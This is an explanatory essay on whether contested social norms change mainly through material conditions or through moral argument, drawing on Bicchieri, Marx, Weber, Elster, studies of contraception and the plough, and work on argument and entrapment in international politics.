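# How contested norms change: material conditions and moral argument

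## What is in dispute when a norm is said to change through argument or through material conditions?

A social norm is an unwritten rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Norms differ from place to place and change over time. Two hundred years ago, Chinese families bound the feet of millions of girls, and the economy of the United States thrived on slavery. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes how people have begun to condemn some things they used to regard as neutral, such as sexism at work, and have stopped condemning others, such as lending money at interest or marrying someone of another race.

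Social theorists have long disagreed about why norms change. Some argue that norms follow changes in technology, prices and interests. Others argue that people are persuaded by moral arguments that a practice is wrong. The answer matters to anyone who wants to establish a new norm, because it determines whether they should focus on persuading people or on changing how much people lose by following the norm.

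### What counts as a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri counts a rule as a norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and prefer to follow it provided they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that those others might punish a breach or reward compliance.

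A norm can exist on this definition even if hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri's example comes from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. An Ik man with a leaking roof would mend it at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave him owing a favour. Turnbull saw people going to great lengths to avoid reciprocating, which makes sense only if they all recognised a norm of reciprocity.

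A norm differs from private belief and from law. Bicchieri imagines a country where many people sincerely condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread and people tolerate it. That country has no norm against bribery. A norm can also exist without private support. Many women in a community may dislike wearing the veil, yet each may wear it because she believes the others think she should. A norm also differs from a shared habit. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect their neighbours to do the same, but they wear them because of the cold, not because of that expectation.

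Bicchieri also separates social norms from moral rules, which require commitment whatever others do. She concedes in a footnote that even these commitments can give way, and cites the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. In her view, whether a rule is moral or social depends on a person's attitude to it, so the same rule can be moral for one person and social for her neighbour.

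A contested norm is an existing or proposed norm that a substantial part of the group rejects. Changing those members' private opinions is not enough to change the norm, as the bribery case shows, so a shift in opinion is weak evidence that the norm has changed.

### The two accounts

The materialist account says that norms change mainly because material conditions change. Material conditions are whatever determines what people gain or lose by following or breaking a norm: technology, prices, the demand for labour, property, legal liability, and military or market competition. When these conditions shift, some people begin to lose by following an old rule or gain by following a new one. Their behaviour changes first, and their moral opinions follow. *Why values change*, a list of rival theories on the blog Nintil, includes a version in which people may regard women as lower in status where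 women lack access to contraception and abortion, and come to regard them as equals once they gain access. The blogger had no source to hand for this theory, so it is more useful as an example than as evidence. A materialist can accept that people argue about norms, but holds that an argument wins when people no longer stand to lose too much by accepting it.

On the argument account, norms change mainly because people are persuaded. Argument here means giving reasons or evidence to change what people believe is right or true, as distinct from threatening, paying or bargaining with them. The philosopher Rebecca Goldstein made this case in a 2012 TED talk with the psychologist Steven Pinker, excerpted in Farnam Street's *Can We Reason Our Way to a Better Morality?* She said that contradictions bother people once they have to face them. In her account, a thinker writes an essay pointing out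 that readers treat some group in a way they would never accept for themselves. The essay spreads, people debate it in coffee houses and at dinner parties, it reaches legislators, and its conclusion eventually becomes common sense, "erasing the tracks of the original argument". Pinker, playing devil's advocate, asked whether people don't just stick with whatever suits their interests or the culture they grew up in. Goldstein's last step makes her account hard to test by asking people, because most of those who now find slavery repugnant could not name the argument that convinced them, as both she and a materialist would predict.

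### A simple model

An inequality helps to show where the two accounts part. It is an illustration, and does not assume that people really add up their motives this way. A person follows a norm if

m + s·p ≥ c

Here c is the cost to her of following the norm instead of breaking it, net of any fine or lawsuit a breach would bring, and m is the weight of her own conviction. The variable p is the share of other people she expects to follow the norm, from 0 to 1, and s is what their compliance adds: their approval, the sanctions she avoids and, in a market, the assurance that rivals will not undercut her.

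The form comes from economics. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review a line of models that began with George Akerlof. In Akerlof's model, a person who breaks a norm gains materially, but she feels discomfort if she believes in the norm and loses reputation in proportion to the share of people who support it. She therefore complies when the discomfort and lost reputation together at least match the gain, which is the inequality above. A later model by Raúl López-Pérez uses the share of people who follow the norm instead, as p does. The difference matters in cases like the veil, where p can be close to 1 although few people approve.

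In these terms, a rule is a habit when c is zero or less, as with the winter coat. When m alone is at least as large as c, the person complies whatever others do and is treating the rule as a moral one. A rule is a norm in Bicchieri's sense when conviction alone is too weak to make the person comply but the conduct of others can make up the difference. She then complies once p reaches (c − m)/s, which is her threshold. How thresholds are distributed in a group affects whether a norm changes gradually or all at once.

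On the materialist account, c changes, and s can also change, because the strength of competition determines how badly an undercut firm suffers. On the argument account, m changes. Evidence can also change p. *The Rules We Live By* cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every landlord questioned in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. An accurate report of those answers would have raised p without changing anyone's morals.

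### Sufficient, necessary, or merely faster

People who say that argument changes norms may mean that argument is enough to bring the change about, that the change could not happen without it, or that it speeds up a change already under way.

| Conviction (m) | Cost (c) | m + s·p | Does she follow the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

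Here persuasion and the fall in cost are each necessary, and neither is sufficient. That result depends on the numbers. An argument strong enough to lift m to 5 would have sufficed at the old cost, and at a cost of 3 she would have adopted the norm without any argument. If the cost starts at 6 and falls by one unit every decade, she adopts the norm after thirty years with m at 2, and after ten with m at 4. In that case argument only accelerates the change, though twenty years is a long time for the people harmed by the old practice.

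The claim that a good argument is sufficient to change a norm is the easiest to attack. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied duelling among British aristocrats, foot-binding and the Atlantic slave trade for his book *The Honor Code*. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, many people agreed that these practices were wrong long before effective movements arose against them. A review of the book, Barnes & Noble's *the honor code*, quotes his conclusion that it wasn't "that people were bowled over by new moral arguments". He thinks the difference was honour, meaning people's concern for their own standing and their community's. In the model, honour belongs to s, so a norm can change through something other than conviction or cost. Appiah's observation counts against the sufficiency of argument, but it leaves open whether the practices would have ended if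 nobody had ever argued against them.

The jurist Richard Posner argued in *The Problematics of Moral and Legal Theory* (1997) that academic moral philosophy lacks both the cogency and the emotional power to change what people believe or do. Leiter Reports (2004), a philosophy blog, quotes him calling the field's tools "too feeble to override either narrow self-interest" or the moral intuitions people already have. But he granted that "moral entrepreneurs" have this power, and such campaigners give reasons, among other things. Someone who holds that norms change through argument can therefore accept his criticism of academic philosophy without conceding much.

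On whether moral argument is necessary, Goldstein holds that the arguments against slavery and public hanging "had to be made". A possible counterexample is the long fall in European violence from about 1450, which Sauer and colleagues report. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell credit it largely to states getting better at keeping the peace, and doubt that people became less inclined to kill. If they are right, conduct improved enormously without moral persuasion. It is less clear that a norm changed, because someone who refrains from violence for fear of punishment is obeying a law rather than a norm.

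One dispute is over how much argument must contribute before it counts as a cause worth naming. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, suggest that, at a minimum, change would have to slow noticeably or stall without moral reasoning. They discuss the decline of hostility to gay people in North America and Western Europe, and ask what we should think if reasoning turned out to be the main cause of a tenth of the changed attitudes. That might be enough, but one per cent might not be. Writers on the subject seldom give a figure, so people who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether argument contributed enough to count.

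### Direct and indirect causes

Rehren and Blunden also separate two ways argument might work. Argument is a direct cause if it persuades most of those who change. It is an indirect cause if it persuades a few, whose view then spreads by other means, such as prestige, conformity, or legal and economic pressure. In the model, direct persuasion raises m for most people, while indirect persuasion raises m for only a few and everyone else responds to a higher p, a higher s or a lower c.

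In a 2011 book that Rehren and Blunden quote, Pinker himself takes the direct view, crediting past improvements to better thinking by everyone as well as to a few outstanding thinkers. Goldstein's account is mixed, since much in it depends on leaders, legislators and what eventually passes for common decency. Rehren and Blunden think the evidence for the direct route is poor, but they mostly do not challenge the indirect route. Showing that most people never reasoned their way to a new norm therefore does not refute every form of the argument account.

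The indirect route makes the two accounts harder to tell apart, especially when law is involved. Suppose fifty legislators are persuaded that a practice is wrong and vote for heavy fines. For the rest of the country c has fallen, and a historian who looks only at ordinary people will find a textbook materialist case. An advocate of argument will point to the fifty legislators. A materialist will ask why they were open to persuasion in that decade, when the same pamphlets had been on sale for a century. Settling the dispute requires examining whether the legislators voted with or against their own interests.

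### What evidence could separate the accounts

Arguments and material conditions tend to change together. As Nintil observes, technology, wealth and liberal values occur together, so almost any theory of moral change will fit the broad trend. According to Rehren and Blunden, historical data support a causal claim only if the supposed cause varies with the effect, comes before it, and no third factor explains both.

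The order of events offers some evidence of whether argument or material conditions drove a change. Opposition on principle should have spread before the practice became unprofitable if argument drove it, whereas the price or the technology should have changed first if material conditions did. But Rehren and Blunden point out that many public speakers may be joining a shift that other causes had already started, so a surge of pamphlets shortly before a reform is weak evidence that argument caused it.

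Comparing places helps more, because some regions heard the same arguments under different material conditions, while others had similar conditions but only one had a campaign. Province-level data can mislead, however. If many people in a province read the reformers and many gave up the practice, these may have been different people, in which case reading the reformers doesn't explain why people gave it up. Rising incomes can also confuse the comparison, since they might make people both more curious about the lives of others and readier to take their side. Argument would then seem to work wherever people have grown richer.

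The most informative cases are those in which one factor was missing. If a norm changed after the practice became less costly to give up, and nobody had campaigned for the change, then argument was not necessary in that case. If a norm changed during a campaign while the practice was still as profitable as ever, then a fall in that cost was not necessary. Clean examples are rare, and in most of them it is debatable whether the factor was really missing.

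### Why safety norms are a hard case

A safety norm asks people or organisations to bear a cost now to lower a risk of harm. For example, a factory fits a guard that slows the machine, or a company holds back an AI model for further tests. The cost is certain and usually quantifiable. The harm avoided never happens, and it would often have fallen on someone else. In the model, c is observable, while m depends on a belief about a probability. People already think injury is bad, so the argument has to persuade them that this precaution prevents enough of it to be worth the money, but years without an accident can look like proof that it doesn't.

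The share p is also hard to observe. *The Rules We Live By* notes that when a norm forbids something, we normally see only that the act is absent, and we cannot tell whether the norm is the reason without asking people about their beliefs and expectations. When conduct is private, people judge compliance by its visible consequences, and may go on believing in a norm that most have quietly abandoned. Bicchieri hypothesizes that such norms therefore last longer than others, and may then decay very quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public. Her example is premarital sex, but the reasoning also applies to precautions taken inside factories, since a clean record may mean that every firm is careful or that several have been lucky.

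Mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic was an easier case than most. In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, the benefit of a mask rises with the number of people infected, and faster spread of the virus or stricter policy can tip a population into almost universal mask-wearing. The modelled habit was more likely to outlast the danger in cultures with strong norms and little tolerance for deviance. These results come from equations, not observations of real crowds. But people in the model had a current measure of the risk, and real pedestrians could see who was wearing a mask. A firm deciding whether to pay for a precaution against a rare disaster often has neither kind of information.

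## How could a change in material conditions change what people think is right?

A new technology or a change in prices can change what people do, but a materialist also has to explain how the change in behaviour leads to a change in belief. People who begin to profit from a practice might still think it wrong and live with a bad conscience. The most famous writer in the materialist tradition hardly explained why they come to approve of it, and others have explained it in different ways.

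### Marx and the economic structure

In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx recalls his embarrassment when, as editor of a Rhineland newspaper in 1842–43, he had to discuss material interests, including those raised by the provincial assembly's debates on thefts from forests. He came to think that law and politics had their roots in the way people make a living, not in a general development of the human mind.

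In his theory, every society has certain productive forces at any given time, roughly its tools, skills and raw materials. To use them, people enter into relations of production that they did not choose, such as those between lord and serf or between owner and wage worker. These relations make up the economic structure, on which law and politics rest and to which "forms of social consciousness" correspond. As the productive forces grow, they come into conflict with the existing property relations, which once helped production and now hold it back. An era of social revolution then begins, and law and ideas change "sooner or later".

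Argument has a place in this theory, because people become conscious of the conflict and "fight it out" in legal, religious and philosophical terms. But Marx warns against explaining a period by what its people believed about themselves. He adds that a society takes up only the problems it can solve, because a problem arises only when the conditions for solving it exist or are forming.

The preface doesn't make clear how ideas come to correspond to an economic structure. Because "sooner or later" sets no time limit, a norm that hasn't changed never counts as evidence against the theory.

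### Does a norm exist because it is useful?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to fill the gap in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) with functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen argued that a society likewise has the legal and political institutions it has because they stabilise its economic structure. Extended to norms, the idea would be that people in an industrial town praise punctuality because it suits factories. The explanation rests on a fact that was already true of the town, that its factories would run better if people were punctual, so it does not put the effect before the cause.

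Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985) and in earlier articles that a norm's benefit does not by itself explain the norm. Punctuality might have come from monasteries or railway timetables and suited factory owners by luck. To rule that out, one must show a feedback mechanism by which the benefit, through the people who receive it, keeps the norm going. Natural selection provides such a mechanism for anatomical features such as bones, but Elster saw no general equivalent in societies.

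Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. He is right, but the evidence would have to be a pattern across many societies, in which the norm appears where it would be useful and rarely elsewhere. A historian studying one case has no such pattern and so needs to show the mechanism.

Material conditions could change moral views in several ways. A mill owner who sees that punctual workers are good for business may pay for a Sunday school to teach punctuality. Families may copy neighbours who prosper. People may also persuade themselves that whatever they profit from is right, since it is unpleasant to live off something one condemns. Historians who explain foot-binding by the value of girls' handwork, or the end of slavery by falling profits, need some mechanism like these to explain how economic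 conditions affected what people thought was right.

### Ideas as switchmen

The sociologist Max Weber agreed with Marx that interests drive conduct, but he thought ideas often determine the direction it takes. In a 1915 essay introducing his studies of the world religions, he compared ideas to railway switchmen, who set which track a train takes. Many people want salvation, for example, but their picture of the world determines what they want to be saved from and whether they seek salvation through ritual or hard work.

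Weber held that people have "ideal" interests, such as salvation, as well as material ones. If he is right, the same economic change can produce different norms in societies that start with different ideas. When a new trade route makes lending at interest profitable, a merchant who believes that usurers go to hell has a reason not to lend that an unbelieving rival lacks. We could not predict from prices alone which norm each merchant's community would adopt.

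### Energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues that the energy people capture from their surroundings, as food, fuel and raw materials, limits how they can organise themselves, and that each form of organisation favours certain values. Foragers, who live in small bands with little property, tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies rely on people accepting the rule of lords over peasants and of men over women, and they tolerate less violence. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, educated workers. Their members mostly reject political and sexual hierarchy, accept some inequality of wealth, and tolerate violence even less.

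Morris proposes a mechanism in which people try out many arrangements, and societies whose values suit their source of energy outdo the rest. But this competition takes centuries or millennia, so it is difficult to observe, and with only three broad types of society to compare, many other theories would fit the same evidence.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in the same volume that Morris describes values from the outside. A farmer who values obedience thinks that obedience is right, not that it suits an economy based on grain. If he came to believe that he valued it only because the grain economy needed it, he would lose his reason for valuing it. Korsgaard distinguishes the values people happen to hold from those that are worth holding. She suggests that people have some ability to recognise which values are worth holding, but that social pressures can distort this ability,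 so the hierarchies of the farming age may have been a long distortion.

Morris could be right about why values spread even if Korsgaard is right about what justifies them. But her reply also matters for the causal question, because if people give up a norm when they learn that it merely serves an economy, the materialist explanation is itself an argument that can change norms.

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer lists technology and growing populations among the causes of moral improvement, along with social movements and new moral insights. In his account, people extend moral standing to more individuals when societies grow larger, and institutions then preserve the gain.

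### Practices in crisis

In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014), the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi links material change to changes in norms through the failure of practices. She regards a society's practices as attempts to solve problems. A practice is in crisis when it creates problems that people can't solve with the means it provides, and norms change as people look for a solution. In one of her cases, taken from Hegel, a market society expects everyone to earn both a living and self-respect by working, yet its labour market leaves willing people without work. Charity would feed them, but it would not give them the social standing that comes with earning a living. People then have to change either the practice or the norm.

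On this view, a slump in employment becomes a crisis only because people already believe that anyone willing to work should be able to earn a living. Jaeggi's account thus requires both the material change and the existing norm, which makes it more plausible than a theory based on either alone. It is also harder to test, because a crisis is easier to identify after the norm has changed than before. A practice may also work well for the people who run it while it ruins others, and someone must then persuade those who benefit that this ruin counts as a failure.

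### What a new technology does to a norm

More specific mechanisms are easier to check. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) draws several from four historical cases in which technology contributed to a large moral change.

A technology can alter the payoffs of following a norm. Payoffs here include anything a person values, such as honour or the welfare of animals. An important case is a group whose members already think a practice is wrong but feel they would lose too much by stopping. When a technology reduces that loss, they act on the belief they already held. In the inequality m + s·p ≥ c, the cost c has fallen while conviction, m, has stayed the same. Inventing a cheaper guard for a factory machine would lower c in the same way for a norm of guarding machines.

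How hard a practice is to give up can also affect whether people think it is wrong. Hopster and colleagues suggest that self-interest, or the belief that there is no alternative, may keep people from ever asking the question. This comes closest to explaining how a change in behaviour could lead to a change in belief. If people no longer need the practice, they are freer to consider the arguments against it, and those arguments may then raise m where they had no effect before.

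New options matter for that reason. Pistols let men without fencing training fight duels. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whom Hopster and colleagues cite, thinks wage labour helped critics of slavery because they could point to it as a workable replacement. Hopster and colleagues expect something similar from meat grown without animals. Vegetarian food has been available for a long time, but many people won't give up the taste of meat. In a 2015 poll nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. A substitute that tastes the same would show how much of this gap between opinion and conduct is due to taste.

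Technology can also make a harm visible or hide it. Activists use phones and hidden cameras to film animals suffering on factory farms. Vaccines and antibiotics made those farms possible, and industrial methods help keep the suffering out of public sight. The number of suffering animals could therefore rise while fewer people object, because fewer people see them.

Hopster and colleagues reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology fixes its norms. Campaigners and their opponents often use the same devices. Farmers, for example, also put up cameras to police their farms.

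### Contraception and premarital sex

*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) explains the decline of the American norm against premarital sex with equations and a century of data, which few materialist explanations have. The model also has the sort of feedback mechanism that Elster asked for, because the people who benefit from the norm work to instil it.

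In 1900, 6 per cent of American women had had premarital sex by the age of 19. By 2002 the figure was 75 per cent. Over the same period, the annual chance that a sexually active girl would become pregnant fell from 72 to 28 per cent. More teenagers used contraception, and the methods improved.

A girl in the model weighs pleasure against risk. In simplified notation, she has premarital sex if

g > r × (L + H − E)

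Here g is the pleasure she expects and r is the risk of becoming pregnant during her teens. L is the harm a birth outside marriage would do to her later earnings and her choice of husband. H is the shame she would feel at such a birth, and E is the reduction in that shame if many of her peers are also having sex. The economists estimate that r fell from 45 per cent in 1900 to 20 per cent in 2000. If L + H − E stayed at 10 units, g would have had to exceed 4.5 units in 1900 but only 2 units in 2000.

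H depends on the girl's parents. They care about her later standard of living, so they spend time and effort teaching her to be ashamed, until further effort is no longer worthwhile to them. The return on that effort depends on r in two ways. The girl weights the shame by r because she would feel it only if she became pregnant, and her parents weight their own loss by r for the same reason. Other things being equal, the return is therefore proportional to r squared, and a fall in r from 45 to 20 per cent cuts it by about four-fifths. Parents would then have much less reason to teach their daughters shame, even if they loved them as much as ever.

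Churches and governments had their own reason to stigmatise premarital sex, because they paid for the upkeep of abandoned and fatherless children. An English statute of 1610 sent unmarried mothers to a house of correction for a year if the parish might have to support their children. In eighteenth-century Ireland, churchwardens hired nurses to secretly collect foundlings and leave them in the next parish. In an extended version of the model, the church and state stigmatise premarital sex to reduce births outside marriage, and they too put less effort into this as contraception improves.

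Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match American society around 2000 and then fed in the record of contraceptive failure since 1900.

| Women who had had premarital sex by age 19 | 1900 | About 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States data | 6% | 75% |
| Model with parents only | 26% | 64% |
| Model with parents, church and state | 17% | 64% |

The figures for 2000 are a poor test, because the economists fitted the model to that period. (Their target was 65 per cent rather than 75, taken from a survey that included older women.) The figures for 1900 are a better test. For that year, the basic model predicts more than four times the actual rate of premarital sex, and the extended model nearly three times. The falling risk of pregnancy can account for a large part of the change, but something else must have held back many girls in 1900, perhaps a moral conviction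 that did not depend on calculating the risk.

In the basic model, the share of girls who have premarital sex rises from 26 to 64 per cent, and weaker moral teaching by parents explains only 11 of those 38 points. If parents keep up their 1900 level of effort, the share still reaches 53 per cent. But their teaching matters a great deal in 1900, when 82 per cent of girls would have had premarital sex if parents had taught no shame. Shame also affected behaviour long after contraception became easy to get. Among American schoolgirls surveyed in the mid-1990s who had not yet had sex, those whose sense of shame was weaker by one standard deviation were about 5 percentage points more likely to start before the next survey.

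Behaviour changed before opinion did, which favours the materialist account. In 1968, about 40 per cent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15 per cent of women thought it was acceptable even some of the time. By 1983 the first figure had risen to 73 per cent and the second to 45 per cent.

But the model explains little about how opinion followed. The economists assume that the share of a generation who had premarital sex equals the share who approve of it, so attitudes in the model change only as younger women replace older ones. Actual approval tripled in fifteen years. Younger women alone could have produced that rise only if nearly all of them approved, so some older women had probably changed their minds, which the model doesn't allow.

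Churches and governments also may not have acted from the motive assumed in the model. American states lost most of their power to discriminate against children born outside marriage after *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968). The timing fits the model, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the equal protection of the laws, not on the cost of charity. The Catholic Church still opposes almost every form of contraception, although its members have had the same technology as everyone else.

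People who had been persuaded that women should control their own fertility helped to improve contraception, and so to change material conditions. The campaigner Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick funded research that led to the pill. Hopster and colleagues think the pill contributed substantially to the wider change in sexual morality. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think it made little difference to teenagers, few of whom used it, but they also credit the birth control movement with teaching teenagers about contraception.

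### Norms that outlive their causes

In one thought experiment with the contraception model, a girl grows up in a country with poor contraception and moves at about 15 to one where it is good. She is less likely to have premarital sex than girls born there, because her parents raised her for the old conditions. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found a similar effect in real data, and it has lasted for generations.

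They were testing a hypothesis that the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Men and women can share the work of preparing soil with hoes and digging sticks. Ploughing takes more arm and hand strength and is harder to combine with childcare. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. In plough societies, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to believe that women naturally belonged there. The proposed mechanism is cultural selection, in which beliefs that are useful under local conditions spread.

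To test this, Alesina and colleagues used anthropological records of more than a thousand pre-industrial ethnic groups. Women did less of the farm work in groups that used ploughs. The economists then matched the groups to modern speakers of 7,612 languages and estimated what share of each country's population has ancestors who used ploughs. Across 165 countries, after allowing for income, climate and other differences, female labour force participation in 2000 was 12.4 percentage points lower where everyone descends from plough users than where nobody does. The average rate was about 51 per cent. In countries where more people descend from plough users, women also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament, though the difference in seats was statistically significant only after the economists allowed for income.

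The causation might run the other way if societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To check, the economists used the fact that wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. Where these crops grow well depends on soil and climate, not on attitudes toward women. People whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye tend to have less equal norms today. That makes reverse causation less likely, although land can also affect a society in other ways.

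Most of these people's descendants no longer plough, but Alesina and colleagues offer several reasons why the norm might persist. Belief in inequality between men and women can lead to unequal property and voting laws, or to industries that rely on male strength, and those then keep the belief profitable. A materialist can accept both explanations because a material condition still supports the norm, even if the norm helped create that condition. But beliefs about what is proper also work as rules of thumb, which people apply widely to avoid working out each case and pass on to their children.

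Researchers can separate these explanations by studying the children of immigrants, who grow up in Europe or the United States under the same laws and in the same labour markets as their neighbours, but with different family traditions. Those whose ancestors used the plough are less supportive of equality between men and women, and the women are less likely to have jobs. At least part of the norm therefore persists through people's beliefs, independently of any law or industry that rewards it.

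This rules out a simple materialist account in which norms follow current material conditions. Boserup's hypothesis still gives a material explanation of how the norm arose, but that may not explain why people follow it now. A materialist who allows for a delay has to estimate its length. The norm against premarital sex gave way within a few decades of better contraception, whereas beliefs about women's work have outlasted the plough in many families. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ask why sexual prohibitions fell so fast when religious dietary rules did not, and suggest that sexual desire is unusually strong and that people can break the rule in private. Privacy might also explain the contrast with women's work, since a job outside the home is hard to hide from neighbours.

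The persistence of norms also has limits. Almost all of Western Europe used the plough, so the plough cannot explain differences within the region. Norms about women's work there changed greatly in the second half of the twentieth century, even though the ancestry of most of the population did not. By then few families depended on the plough. Once a norm has lost its original economic support, it rests on people's convictions and what they expect of one another, both of which might change through argument.

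## How could argument change a norm?

An argument can change a norm by convincing people that the norm is wrong, but it can also affect people it doesn't convince. For example, a government that makes a promise cynically may still keep it to protect its reputation. Philosophers and political scientists have described several ways that arguments might change norms. These differ in how many people must be persuaded and whether anyone must be sincere.

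### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think people change their moral views through consistency reasoning. As Rehren and Blunden explain it, this starts when a person judges two similar cases differently. Suppose a man thinks it is wrong to kick a dog but sees nothing wrong with keeping a pig in a crate too small to turn round in. He then realises that the cases are alike in every respect he considers morally relevant, since both animals feel pain and neither has harmed anyone. He can either live with the contradiction, which means giving up any claim to have a good reason for either judgement, or revise whichever judgement seems weaker to him. Kumar and Campbell think people often revise, because they dislike inconsistency.

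The man could also become consistent by deciding that kicking dogs is fine. Kumar and Campbell expect people to become more inclusive only if they have accurate beliefs about what a group's members are like and how others treat them. Someone who believes that poor people are lazy thinks he has a reason to treat them differently. The demand for consistency affects him only after evidence that they are not lazy removes that reason.

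Peter Singer described a similar process on a larger scale in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thinks evolution disposed humans to care about their relatives and their own group. But a woman who defends her conduct to her neighbours has to give reasons that they could accept too, so she can't just say that it suits her. She has to treat her interests as no more important than theirs. She can then ask why her group's interests should matter more than a foreigner's, and why human interests should matter more than those of other animals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't see how far it will take them.

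In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes William Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who read an attack on slavery by the moral philosopher Francis Wayland in 1835. Brisbane found that he couldn't refute it without rejecting his own republican principles, and he later freed the people he had enslaved and moved north. But people often live up to their values only selectively or partially, as a historian of abolition says in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*.

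Kumar and Campbell also expect changes made by reasoning to last longer than changes that spread through prestige, because people who have reasoned their way to a view understand why they hold it. That may be true of the first generation, but if later generations forget the argument, as Rebecca Goldstein thinks they do, its quality can't keep the norm in place. The experimental evidence is also weak. The studies Kumar and Campbell cite are about trolley problems, and Rehren and Blunden think other explanations fit the results at least as well.

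### Reasons that others can accept

A person can check her own views for consistency, but other people are better at noticing what she has overlooked. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that it is true, that it is right by the norms that apply, and that she means it. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker is then obliged to give a reason. Suppose a manager tells a worker to clear a jammed machine while it is running and says that this is safe. The worker can reply that it isn't safe, that no manager has the right to ask this of him, or that the manager doesn't really believe it is safe.

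For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where rank and threats have no influence. This is a test of whether a norm is justified, not an explanation of why norms change. The political scientist Thomas Risse used the idea to explain what governments do. Scholars of international relations had mostly debated whether states calculate their advantage or follow norms. *Let's Argue!* (Risse 2000) added a third possibility, that they argue. Governments that bargain exchange threats and offers without changing what they want, while governments that argue are prepared to change their minds about the facts or even about their own interests. Risse thinks arguing requires speakers to share some understanding of the world and to treat one another as equals.

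One of his cases comes from the talks that ended the Cold War. In May 1990, President Bush argued to Mikhail Gorbachev that the Helsinki accords, which the Soviet Union had signed, let every state choose its own alliances, so a united Germany could choose NATO. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of his advisers. Bush had appealed to a principle that Gorbachev already accepted. But Gorbachev also wanted Western trade and credit and had few ways to keep Germany out of NATO, so bargaining could explain his agreement equally well.

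Public justification can change what a person expects others to do as well as what she believes. In the inequality m + s·p ≥ c, a person who changes her mind alone raises only m, her own conviction. If she hears others accept the same reason, she also learns that they are likely to comply, which raises p, the share of people she expects to follow the norm. Risse (2004), in *Global Governance and Communicative Action*, therefore has some grounds for recommending argument as "soft steering" for global institutions, few of which can force a state to do anything.

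Few political debates meet Habermas's conditions. Ministers often speak to impress voters at home, and many speakers have no intention of changing their minds.

### The force of hypocrisy

Insincere reasons can still constrain the people who give them. Jon Elster studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. A delegate who admitted favouring a rule because it would make him richer would have won few votes, so he had to find a principle that supported it. If the principle matched his interests too neatly, listeners would recognise his self-interest. Once he had endorsed the principle in public, he couldn't easily drop it when it worked against him. He might therefore end up defending a fairer rule than the one he wanted. Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

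The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used a similar idea in *The Community Trap* (2001) to explain why the European Union agreed to admit former communist countries. For decades, Western European governments had said that their community was open to all European democracies. They risked little by saying so while half the continent was under Soviet control. After 1989, Poland, Hungary and others asked to join, and several member states expected to lose subsidies or influence if the EU admitted them. Supporters of enlargement reminded these states of their own treaties and speeches. The reluctant governments couldn't openly refuse without discrediting what they had claimed to stand for, and eight former communist countries joined in 2004.

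Entrapment leaves m unchanged and raises s, because a government that breaks its word also loses credibility. This works only if an audience remembers the promise and cares about it. A trapped government can still delay or use vague language, and a cautious government will avoid making promises. Entrapment also needs a principle that people already accept in public, so it is better at extending an old norm to new cases than at establishing a new one.

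Sometimes entrapment leads to real persuasion. In a 1999 essay reprinted in Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, he and Kathryn Sikkink describe how governments that violate human rights respond to pressure. At first they deny that outsiders have any right to criticise them. When the pressure grows, they make a few concessions for show, such as releasing some prisoners. They then have to explain why they released these prisoners and not others, and so begin to argue about how to apply the norm instead of whether it applies to them. Later they may ratify treaties and pass laws, and some eventually obey them. But a government can stop at any stage, and some return to repression once the pressure eases.

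### From campaigners to everyone else

A new norm usually starts with a few committed people. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how it might spread in a "life cycle" of three stages. In the first, people who campaign for the norm, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. The Swiss businessman Henry Dunant, for example, saw wounded soldiers left to die after the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Campaigners have to compete with norms that people already hold, and may break them on purpose. British suffragettes smashed windows in defiance of the same standards of ladylike behaviour that opponents used to justify keeping women from voting.

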